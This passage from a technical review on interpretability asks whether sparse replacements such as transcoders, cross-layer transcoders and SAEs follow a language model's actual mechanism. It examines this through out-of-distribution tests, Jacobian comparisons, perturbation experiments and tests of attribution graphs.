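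Summing also has a drawback. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues faced the same choice with crosscoders, which are dictionaries that read and write at several layers. They used summed lengths in all their experiments but noted that joined vectors give a better balance between error and the total number of active features.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, for example the next five. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Lange and colleagues expect it to prevent the worst cases, in which a feature in the first layers accounts for something near the end. It wouldn't prevent shorter skips, and the shortcut in the two-layer toy network would still be possible if features could write beyond their own layer at all.

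Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tested crosscoders with windows of different widths on an 18-layer model. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no width stood out as a good compromise. They were trying to save computation and measured only the loss, so they didn't check whether narrower windows brought the dictionary closer to the model's own steps. The joint report lists limits on how far a CLT feature can write as an open question.

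The joint report also tested "incremental" CLTs, in which a feature has an encoder at every layer and its strength at any point is the sum of the encoders' contributions so far. These performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. Adding the linear path of a skip transcoder brought their performance close to that of ordinary CLTs. These comparisons also used the replacement score, which favours short paths.

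Two other ideas from Lange and colleagues remain untested. One is to penalise CLTs for having far more active features in some layers than in others, but this could make a CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. The other is to reward features whose activity tracks that of the model's neurons in the same layer. In the toy network, a CLT with no active features in layer 1 would then miss the reward for tracking the neuron that computes the answer. In a language model, it is less clear which neurons a feature should track, because most of them are polysemantic.

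## Do differences in mechanism show up on unfamiliar inputs?

It is easy to check whether a language model and its replacement still agree on new text, whereas blocking an intermediate result inside the model is hard. If the two compute differently, they may disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those used to fit the replacement. For example, a transcoder with a datapoint feature gives the correct output for the input it memorised and slightly wrong outputs for similar inputs.

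### Matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

The models used attention to find the open bracket. An attention layer computes two vectors for each token, a query and a key. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. The models had two attention layers. The first apparently computed how deeply each position was nested, and the second used this depth to find the open bracket.

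Friedman and colleagues simplified only the queries and keys of the second layer. One method, projection, keeps only the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Another, clustering, sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group. They computed the directions and groups from 1,000 training strings.

With only 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. Simplifying the model by clustering had the same weakness. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough.

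The simplified layers kept only a rough version of the depth, mainly whether it was odd or even. After the string `([{`, the next closing bracket should be `}`. A layer that could only distinguish odd depths from even ones might pick the `(` at depth 1 instead of the `{` at depth 3. After the string `([`, it couldn't make this mistake, because only one open bracket is at an even depth.

This result partly reflects the difficulty of the strings, not just their unfamiliarity. Six brackets can form only five patterns, but 30 brackets can form more than nine million, so a pattern that appears twice is usually short. Friedman and colleagues also tested new strings from the same source as the training data. Nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns. So the simplified model also failed on ordinary data, and had looked good because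 the familiar test set was unusually easy.

Nesting brackets more than ten levels deep was a greater change, and the original model's accuracy fell to about 75%. A simplified version with eight dimensions did worse, failing at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. At shallower depths, the two models made similar mistakes, often choosing a bracket two levels too high or too low, so the simplified version could help explain the original's errors at familiar depths but not at greater ones.

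### A replacement that generalises too well

A third simplification, one-hot attention, doesn't depend on any data. It gives all the attention to the best-matching token. It matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but also spread more over other tokens. If the right bracket gets only 40% of the attention, the other tokens can spoil the original's prediction, while one-hot attention ignores them.

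A researcher who relied on this replacement would expect the model to handle deep nesting better than it does. The replacement had passed the test on new patterns, so agreement on one kind of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

Whether one-hot attention is a different mechanism is debatable. Both models find the open bracket by its depth, but the replacement puts all its attention on one position. A disagreement on new inputs shows that the replacement isn't an exact copy, but the models may differ only in precision and not in the steps they follow.

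### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each model had 16 attention heads, each of which attends to earlier text separately. The researchers simplified one head at a time by projection and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same.

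Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages, but there was no clear gap for deeply nested Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code, unlike their artificial strings, other nearby clues also help predict the closing bracket.

The gaps were largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smallest for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying depends on finding exactly the right place, so small errors in the queries and keys can matter a lot. However, 75% agreement is already poor, so a researcher would have noticed the problem by testing on Java alone.

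The researchers counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so the simplified model was wrong whenever the two disagreed. They therefore couldn't have found in this experiment that a simplified model did better than the original, as one-hot attention did with brackets.

Friedman and colleagues consider two explanations for the gaps. The training strings may lack variation that appears in new inputs. If so, fitting the simplification to more varied data would help. Or the model may represent some features only weakly, so they contribute little variance even though its behavior on new inputs depends on them. Any method that keeps the highest-variance directions would then discard these features, even when fitted to suitable data. A reconstruction could also lose them and still have a low FVU, because FVU gives most weight to the same directions.

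### Sparse autoencoders on new text

An SAE can also fail on new data because its dictionary lacks features for that data. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on English educational web pages, then measured how much variance it explained on other text. They also trained small add-on SAEs, each with 1,024 features and trained on one kind of text, to predict what the original SAE had failed to reconstruct.

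| Text | Original SAE | With add-on |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 0.719 | 0.717 to 0.719 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 |

On Japanese, the original SAE left 65% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% on English web pages, although it used slightly more features per token. Each add-on recovered most of the loss with only about five more active features, which suggests that the SAE mainly lacked features for the new text. The Russian add-on also lowered the language model's cross-entropy by 2.66 when the SAE's output replaced the real activations, which means that much of what the SAE had missed affected the model's predictions.

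A change of language doesn't affect every SAE so badly. A published SAE for Llama 3.1 8B explained 0.672 of the variance on the same English pages and 0.657 on Russian, but only 0.551 on chemistry.

In these cases, reconstruction error itself reveals the problem, provided that researchers measure it on the text they want to study. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar check to an image classifier, editing its activations through an SAE only if the SAE's FVU on the new images is low enough. Where the edits would have been harmful, this check brought accuracy back towards that of the unedited classifier. Such a check can reveal missing features, but not a replacement that computes the right values by the wrong steps.

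The number of active features can also change on unfamiliar text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model and its SAEs on children's stories without spelling mistakes. When they put a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active in the layer 6 SAE. They also computed a score that combines reconstruction error with a measure of how unusual the active features were. This score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half of the words had typos.

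Suresh and colleagues conclude that typos make the language model infer concepts that aren't in the text. But typos were also new to the SAE, so it may have needed extra features to approximate an activation that its dictionary didn't fit. Both explanations could be true, because typos do disrupt language models. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. A count of the extra features doesn't show how many of them correspond to something in the model.

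### New combinations and features that don't transfer

An SAE may fail on a new combination of concepts even if it has seen each concept before. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers training data in which concepts 1 and 2 occur together, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. SAEs failed to recover the underlying concepts, while sparse coding succeeded. Sparse coding searches for the best combination of features for each input, while an SAE's encoder applies rules it learned from familiar combinations. Engels and colleagues found that a better search hardly reduced the error of Gemma's SAEs, so the encoder may matter more for unusual combinations than for ordinary text.

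In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether single features keep their meaning when the data change. They looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. On the dataset they used for the search, the best features were right about 80% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations themselves, was right about 90% of the time. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. The SAE contained good features for some of those datasets, but the search on the original dataset hadn't picked them.

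*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on eight datasets that had been altered, for example by translation or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes that used one SAE feature often generalised worse than ordinary probes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found the opposite in image models, where SAE features generalised better than the original activations.

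A feature that fails to transfer may still be accurate. Gemma may use different features to recognise an unsolvable equation and a question about an unknown celebrity. If so, an SAE with separate features for them describes the model correctly, and a single feature that worked on both would be misleading.

More varied training text could help with missing features, but the choice of text matters. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs learn less consistent features across random seeds when the text goes beyond what the model was trained on or can handle. SAEs trained on text generated by the model were more consistent than those trained on instruction datasets. But ordinary web text gave the most consistent features, so researchers don't need to avoid outside data altogether.

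### Transcoders trained on another model's text

The evidence about transcoders is more indirect. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on reasoning transcripts written by the model QwQ-32B, but the smaller of the two models they studied had learned to reason from a different model's transcripts. On the smaller model's own text, the transcoders' lowest rate of disagreement on the top token was 9.2%, as noted earlier. When Hu and colleagues retrained the full MLPs to match the model's predictions, without requiring sparse features, the rate was still 8.5%. This suggests that most of the remaining error came from the mismatch in training data rather than the transcoders' form.

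The training text matched the larger model, QwQ-32B, and the replacement came close to the original's accuracy on reasoning problems. The two models differ in size as well as in training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training text. Both kinds of text are reasoning transcripts, and a replacement that handles the change from one to the other might still fail on less familiar inputs.

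Bushnaq and colleagues avoid part of the problem by decomposing the model's weights into components that add up to the original weights. With every component switched on, they form the original network and so give the same output on any input. But an explanation of a particular answer uses only the few components that seem necessary, and the method for choosing them could still pick the wrong ones on unfamiliar text.

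Average agreement can also hide failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns of this for circuits, subsets of a model's own parts that researchers think produce some behaviour. It cites earlier work in which circuits generalised poorly to inputs chosen to break them. If a replacement uses a wrong mechanism that matters only on rare inputs, a deliberate search is more likely to find those inputs than a random sample of new text is to include them.

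### Is faithfulness only generalisation?

A reader of Lange and colleagues' study of CLTs asked for inputs on which the replacement's output differs greatly from the original's, and suggested giving the toy XOR network numbers other than 1 and −1. The reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it made circuits predict the wrong behaviour on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, but that matching behaviour isn't enough to make it faithful. For example, two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

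Such a test might reveal little in the toy network. Suppose a lookup table computes its final answer from four features like ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), one for each case where the answer is true. It gives the same answer as the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. The answers can differ outside this range. For a = 2, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, the network returns 1 and the table returns 0.5. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained had different weights and might differ from the network even within the range. But with this table, someone could try thousands of new inputs within the range and find no difference in the answers, whereas erasing one intermediate result would expose the difference in mechanism on an ordinary input.

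The multiplication example goes further by assuming that the two methods give the same answer on every input. For 6 × 14, repeated addition goes through 14, 28, 42, 56 and 70 before reaching 84. The school method adds 6 × 4 = 24 to 6 × 10 = 60. Someone who only wants to predict the answer gains nothing from knowing which method the model uses.

The steps matter to someone who wants to change the model or monitor it. If an edit makes the model compute 6 × 4 as 25, a model using the school method returns 85 for 6 × 14, but one using repeated addition still returns 84 because it never computes 6 × 4. A monitor that looks for the running total 42 would work only on the model using repeated addition. An edit or monitor based on an explanation with the wrong steps could therefore fail, even if the explanation predicted every output correctly.

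Showing that the two methods agree on every input is also hard, because nobody can test a language model on every input. Knowing the steps is one of the few ways to predict what the model will do on untested inputs. In a real network, the two methods would probably disagree on some inputs. A network that did one addition per layer would need 5 layers for 6 × 14 but 59 for 60 × 14, so with 30 layers it would fail on the larger problem. A researcher who knew that the network used repeated addition could predict this failure without having seen one. So even someone who cares only about behaviour on new inputs has a reason to want the right mechanism.

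### Separating the methods from inside

An intervention could distinguish the two ways of multiplying. If a researcher changes the running total from 42 to 43 after the third number, repeated addition returns 85. The school method has no such total to change. This narrows the dispute, because an intervention is also an unfamiliar input, supplied partway through the network instead of at the start. If "new inputs" includes altered activations, a test of generalisation can distinguish methods that give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

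But the researcher has to know where the network stores its running total, and the altered state may be one the network never reaches by itself. Its response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in tests of circuits. To isolate a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the model, for instance with zeros or activations from another prompt. The circuit then runs on inputs it wouldn't normally receive.

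Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found for four language tasks. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's, then checked how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower divergence agreed with the full model less often on the new prompts.

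Some of these reversals may arise because KL divergence and agreement on the top answer measure different things. But the choice of replacement signal also mattered. In a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made small and large random changes to a published circuit and compared the resulting versions. The worse version got the better KL score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when the signals were replaced with zeros. Restoring some of the model's original signals corrected 96 of 100 reversals, though the researchers had selected these 100 from the persistent reversals. Their check on new prompts also replaced signals from outside the circuit, so it doesn't show how the circuit behaves inside the intact model either.

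## Can derivatives and interventions reveal a different mechanism?

Interventions can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, but very small changes largely avoid this problem. The Jacobian records the effects of such changes. The Jacobian in the formula for KL divergence covered every layer up to the logits, but a researcher can also compute one for a single MLP. It is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If a transcoder gets the right output from the wrong inputs, its Jacobian should differ from the MLP's.

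### What a layer's Jacobian contains

Take a layer of ReLU units in which unit i reads the input x with weights eᵢ and a bias bᵢ, and writes along a direction dᵢ:

y = d₁·ReLU(e₁·x + b₁) + d₂·ReLU(e₂·x + b₂) + …

A tiny nudge leaves the inactive units at zero, and the active ones respond in proportion to it. The Jacobian is therefore

J = sum of dᵢeᵢᵀ over the active units

where dᵢeᵢᵀ is the table that results from multiplying each number in dᵢ by each number in eᵢ. Every active unit adds one such table, which records what the unit reads and what it writes.

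Olah considers this sum a natural standard form for the weights, because many changes to the raw weights leave the computation the same. For example, doubling a unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights changes neither the layer's output nor dᵢeᵢᵀ. Comparing J across many inputs also shows which units are active together.

The absolute-value model handles each number in its input separately. Its transcoder learned a datapoint feature for the repeated input p, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its strength to all of the first three outputs. On p, the first three outputs respond to nudges in the first three inputs as follows:

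| Output | Model | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both return (1, 1, 1), so the reconstruction error on p is zero. We can compare the Jacobians by treating each as a list of nine numbers and taking the cosine similarity. The products of matching entries add up to 3, and the lengths are √3 and 3, so the similarity is 3/(3√3), or about 0.58. If a datapoint feature replaced 50 ordinary features instead of three, the similarity would be 0.14.

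The Jacobian can't reveal every difference in mechanism, because two layers that give the same output for every input also have the same Jacobian wherever it exists. For example, the model's ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the skip transcoder's 2·ReLU(x) − x use different units, but both have a slope of −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Beyond the output at the tested input, the Jacobian shows how a layer would respond to nearby inputs, which is enough to expose the datapoint feature.

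### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah added a penalty to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. On p, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing it directly for a language model would take a lot of compute. Gemma 3 4B's activations have 2,560 numbers, so each Jacobian would have about 6.6 million entries for every token.

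A method that takes less computation is to nudge the input along a random vector v and compare how the two outputs change. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a network, can do this without building either table. The squared difference between the two changes equals the full penalty on average, apart from a constant that depends on the length of v.

To see why, let each number in v be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be one row of the difference between the tables. That row contributes

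(D₁v₁ + D₂v₂ + D₃v₃)²

Expanding this gives D₁² + D₂² + D₃², since each v² is 1, plus terms such as 2D₁D₂v₁v₂. Each product such as v₁v₂ is 1 half the time and −1 otherwise, so these extra terms average to zero. For the datapoint feature, the estimate is 12 when all three signs agree and 4 otherwise. The signs agree in two of the eight possible patterns, so the average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4)/8 = 6, as it should be.

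In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three individual numbers were still slightly rotated away from the model's own units.

The example suggests why the Jacobian penalty works. Memorising p lowers the average loss per input by 2·λ·r, where r is p's share of the data and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. A Jacobian penalty with weight μ adds 6·μ·r. Both terms are proportional to r, so if μ is more than a third of λ, the datapoint feature raises the total loss however often p appears.

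### How a transcoder could cheat

Training image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks can cause gradient masking, in which a network learns to manipulate its derivatives without becoming more robust. Olah warns that transcoders could do something similar. A feature's effect on the output depends on how strongly it is active, but its effect on the Jacobian depends only on its weights. A transcoder can therefore learn features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have large derivatives.

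Suppose the right output near x = 1 is x itself, but a transcoder returns 1 whatever x is. Its slope is 0 where the model's is 1. It could add the feature

0.01 · ReLU(100x − 99.999)

At x = 1, this feature has a strength of 0.001 and adds only 0.00001 to the output. But the slope of its contribution is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the derivatives now match. At x = 0.9, the feature is inactive, and the transcoder still returns 1.

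A penalty on the number of active features would discourage this, since the extra feature would count as much as any other. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps considerably because it is closer to such a count. But a feature this weak would add almost nothing to the tanh penalty either. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. In this example that product is 1, so the penalty on the extra feature would no longer be negligible.

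### Why a perfect match may be undesirable

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, each neuron helps to represent several of them. Olah gives the example of one active feature spread over ten neurons, which also respond to nudges related to other features that are absent from the text. The Jacobian's singular values measure how much it stretches its inputs along its main directions. In this example, it should have one large singular value, from the active feature, and nine small ones, which are side effects of sharing neurons.

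A transcoder that described only the active feature would be right to leave out the rest. If the nine small values were each a third of the large one, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. To reach 1, the transcoder would have to add features for things that aren't in the text. Olah therefore favours a closer match but not a perfect one. In a real model, nobody knows where the side effects begin, so a low similarity could mean that the transcoder has the wrong mechanism or that it sensibly leaves out side effects.

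### Transcoder derivatives in Gemma

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the match in Gemma 3 with Jacobian alignment, a measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. It is the cosine similarity from the three-number example, applied to the whole Jacobian at each token. They averaged it over 64 web texts of 128 tokens each, leaving out the first three positions.

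Unlike a ReLU unit, each of Gemma's neurons computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a different input direction best produces each case. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units when they look for neuron features, which are transcoder features that closely match a single neuron.

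In Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of six transcoders for models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. There, the other features scored closer to 0.1, and somewhat higher in the last few layers for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

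The best alignment a transcoder can achieve is below 1, so comparing a score of 0.3 with 1 exaggerates how far it falls short. A transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian built from 50 products, while the MLP's combines thousands. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the best match that any Jacobian with so few components could achieve. They also tested the MLP's own most active neurons, keeping as many as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came most of the way to the best possible match, so the transcoders still fell short of what was achievable.

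The neurons have an advantage in this test, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of their own contributions. Neuron features share that advantage, since by definition they resemble individual terms in the sum. The low scores of the other features are more informative. A feature that combines several neurons need not score lower than one that copies a single neuron. Suppose that m neurons are active together, with equal weights and perpendicular directions, and a feature reads and writes the average of their directions. Its alignment with the MLP is the same as that of a feature that copies one of them. Averaging a group of neurons therefore wouldn't explain an alignment near zero.

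A weakness of the measure could explain part of a poor Jacobian alignment score. The measure gives equal weight to small changes in every direction, although real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Training on real activations does little to teach a transcoder to respond correctly to changes that never occur. A transcoder could therefore score poorly and still respond well to the changes that text produces.

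We would also expect low alignment from imperfectly recovered units. If a feature's encoder and decoder each have a similarity of 0.7 to a neuron's, their product has a similarity of only 0.49 to the neuron's contribution. Even with perfect input directions, the transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the Sparse Transformer could have reached an average similarity of at most 0.709 to the true contributions.

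### When errors and derivatives disagree

The pruned neurons had good derivatives despite reconstructing the output poorly. Keeping only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, without any correction, gave an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the high FVU to a normalisation step after the MLP, so much of the error may come from the scale of the output. Jacobian alignment ignores scale, and on that measure the uncorrected neurons matched or beat the transcoder in late layers.

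In several models, the trained linear correction described earlier brought the neurons' KL, but not their FVU, below the transcoders'. According to the paper's appendix, adding a linear path from the layer's input generally brought the FVU below the transcoders' too. But the correction changes what the neurons write, and the Jacobian results are for neurons without it. So Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't show that the version that best matched the model's predictions also has the better derivatives.

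Changing how transcoders are initialized gives a cleaner comparison. Normally each encoder starts in a random direction. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders near the directions of real neurons, the transcoders reached the same loss faster, and the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. They also tried adding a training reward for features that combine at most four neurons. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the FVU by 0.018 and increased the KL, but it also improved the Jacobian alignment. A researcher choosing between these two transcoders by FVU or KL would have picked the ordinary one, even though its derivatives were worse.

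### Features that survive retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether neuron features are the ones that transcoders learn reliably. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts and counted the features whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other transcoder.

| Features in dictionary | Shared between runs | Neuron features | Both | Activity from shared features |
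|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the shared features were neuron features. A dictionary about 30 times larger had only a little over twice as many shared features. Their number levelled off near 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the MLP. Even in the best case, 70% of the activity came from features that didn't reappear.

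Part of the reason may be that these features hardly learned anything. Their encoders still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, and many had barely moved, while the encoders of neuron features had turned almost completely away from theirs. Two runs with different starting directions are unlikely to agree on features that changed so little.

By contrast, a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 that reappeared in another run, so at least four-fifths of the reproducible features weren't copies of neurons. Most of its active features had also moved well away from where they started. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain what these features are.

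This exception matters because the main Jacobian results come from JumpReLU transcoders, while the claim that most reproducible features are neuron features comes from TopK ones. The abstract combines the findings into the claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. The JumpReLU results don't support such a strong claim, since a reproducible feature could describe something real that involves several neurons, or it could be a mistake that every run makes. Checking the Jacobian alignment of those reproducible features separately would help decide between these explanations.

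### Removing features from a calculation

Shabalin and Piotrowski removed features in one case study but didn't test interventions across the transcoders as a whole. Earlier research had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a published transcoder that write to the same part of activation space as those neurons. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 matched them less well.

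They subtracted each chosen feature's contribution from the model's MLP output and measured how often the model still added correctly:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The original 28 neurons | 23.6% |

Removing only the 24 weaker features had no noticeable effect, and only 10 of them were active on addition problems. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that these 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. That doesn't quite fit the table, because if the 24 contributed nothing, removing them along with the other 63 shouldn't have lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. They may carry some of the same information as the closer matches, which the model needs only when those are missing.

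Another case suggests that a feature can be accurate without copying any single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses several neurons with mixed meanings. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar-sounding pieces of words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two features that responded only to "red". A combination of four neurons' output directions matched the two features' decoders with similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. These features describe the neurons' combined effect more clearly than the individual neurons do.

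Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence on cross-layer transcoders is more tentative. In the two open CLTs mentioned earlier, features that resembled a neuron more closely tended to send a smaller share of their output to later layers (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the model and layer). They suggest that the cross-layer connections may be unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers would also resemble no single neuron, so these correlations don't show whether the features summarize the model's computation fairly or take a shortcut.

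They list further limits. They studied base models without chat training, mostly on English text, and nearly all of the models were dense, meaning every token uses the whole MLP. The Jacobian also measures only the response to tiny changes, so a transcoder could match it and still respond wrongly when a feature switches on or off.

### Perturbing both models

Larger interventions can test whether the mechanisms differ. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the activations of an 18-layer language model and its replacement, then compared the effects layer by layer. They used a replacement with error corrections that made it match the original on a single prompt, so any difference after the changes came from how the two models responded to them.

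1. Run both models on a prompt without any change, and record their activations.
2. Change the activation at one token in both models, keeping attention patterns fixed.
3. At each later layer, subtract the original activation from the changed one to find the effect.
4. Compare the two effects by cosine similarity and by squared difference.

The researchers tried adding random directions, adding the encoder directions of features, and changing the strength of an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic, because the model may barely use a random direction, and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder directions.

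One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of exactly 0.4 times their squared length. The cosine similarity after one layer ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where and how the researchers made the change.

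The match got much worse over several layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement keeps its normalisation fixed. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides by the new length before the next layer, but the replacement still divides by the old one, so its next layer receives an input twice as large.

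Bigger dictionaries reproduced the model's activations more accurately, but their responses to perturbations matched the model's less closely in both direction and size. This is some of the most direct evidence from a language model that reconstruction can improve without a better match in mechanism. However, the directions matched only slightly less closely, and the fixed normalisation may account for much of the error in size.

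In the same test, CLTs were not clearly less faithful than per-layer transcoders. Their cosine similarities were about the same. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared difference one layer after the change, but errors then grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders than in CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT's shorter paths give errors fewer chances to build up. Any advantage a CLT has in this test could therefore come from the same property that lets it skip the model's own steps.

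### Testing the arrows in a graph

A replacement can respond imperfectly overall and still identify the most important connections. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activity of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graphs averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that a graph ordered all the effects correctly. They used the absolute size of each change, so this figure doesn't show whether the graphs also predicted which features would become stronger and which weaker.

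Some of the agreement between the graph and interventions is almost guaranteed. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C. With attention fixed, A's direct effect on B depends only on the direction A writes and the direction B reads, and both come from the transcoder. If a researcher removes A's output, B's input must fall by the amount in the graph, even if the original model doesn't use B. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this part "for free". The more informative test is whether C and the final prediction then change as the graph predicts, since those changes also depend on the original MLPs.

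In their study of 36 + 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 at the end of 36, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. This supports the idea of separate paths. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The graph was more reliable for predicting which part of the answer would change than for predicting its new value.

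Many of their other tests were coarse, as they acknowledge. They usually changed several related features at once and tried a range of layers, then used the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. In one example, suppressing the features that promote an acronym's next letter had little effect until the researchers made the intervention five times as strong. A graph can pass tests like these and still be wrong about how strong a connection is or where it acts.

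CLT features are especially hard to test in this way. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the change in layer 3 may result from the change in layer 2. If a researcher adds the feature's output at both layers, layer 3 receives the change directly and also responds to the change in layer 2, so the effect counts twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. But the fixed outputs can't respond to one another, so the test can't show whether one of those layers caused the change in another.

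### Cutting the link between two layers

Whether one layer depends on another is exactly what a skipped step hides. In the toy network from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, layer 0 computes two intermediate results and layer 1 combines them, while a CLT can use a single lookup feature in layer 0. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, the network computes

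e = a − b − 1

h = d − c − 1

i = e + h − 1

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives i = a − b − c + d − 3, the same formula as the lookup feature's. Nudging any of the four inputs therefore has the same effect on the answer in both models, so their Jacobians from the inputs to the final output would be identical.

The Jacobian of layer 1 alone gives a different result. In the network, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount. No CLT feature reads from layer 1, so the CLT's answer doesn't respond to e. Derivatives can therefore reveal the missing step, but only if the researcher measures them at the layer the CLT skipped. Olah proposed Jacobian matching for a single layer, and applying it to each layer of a CLT would penalise this shortcut.

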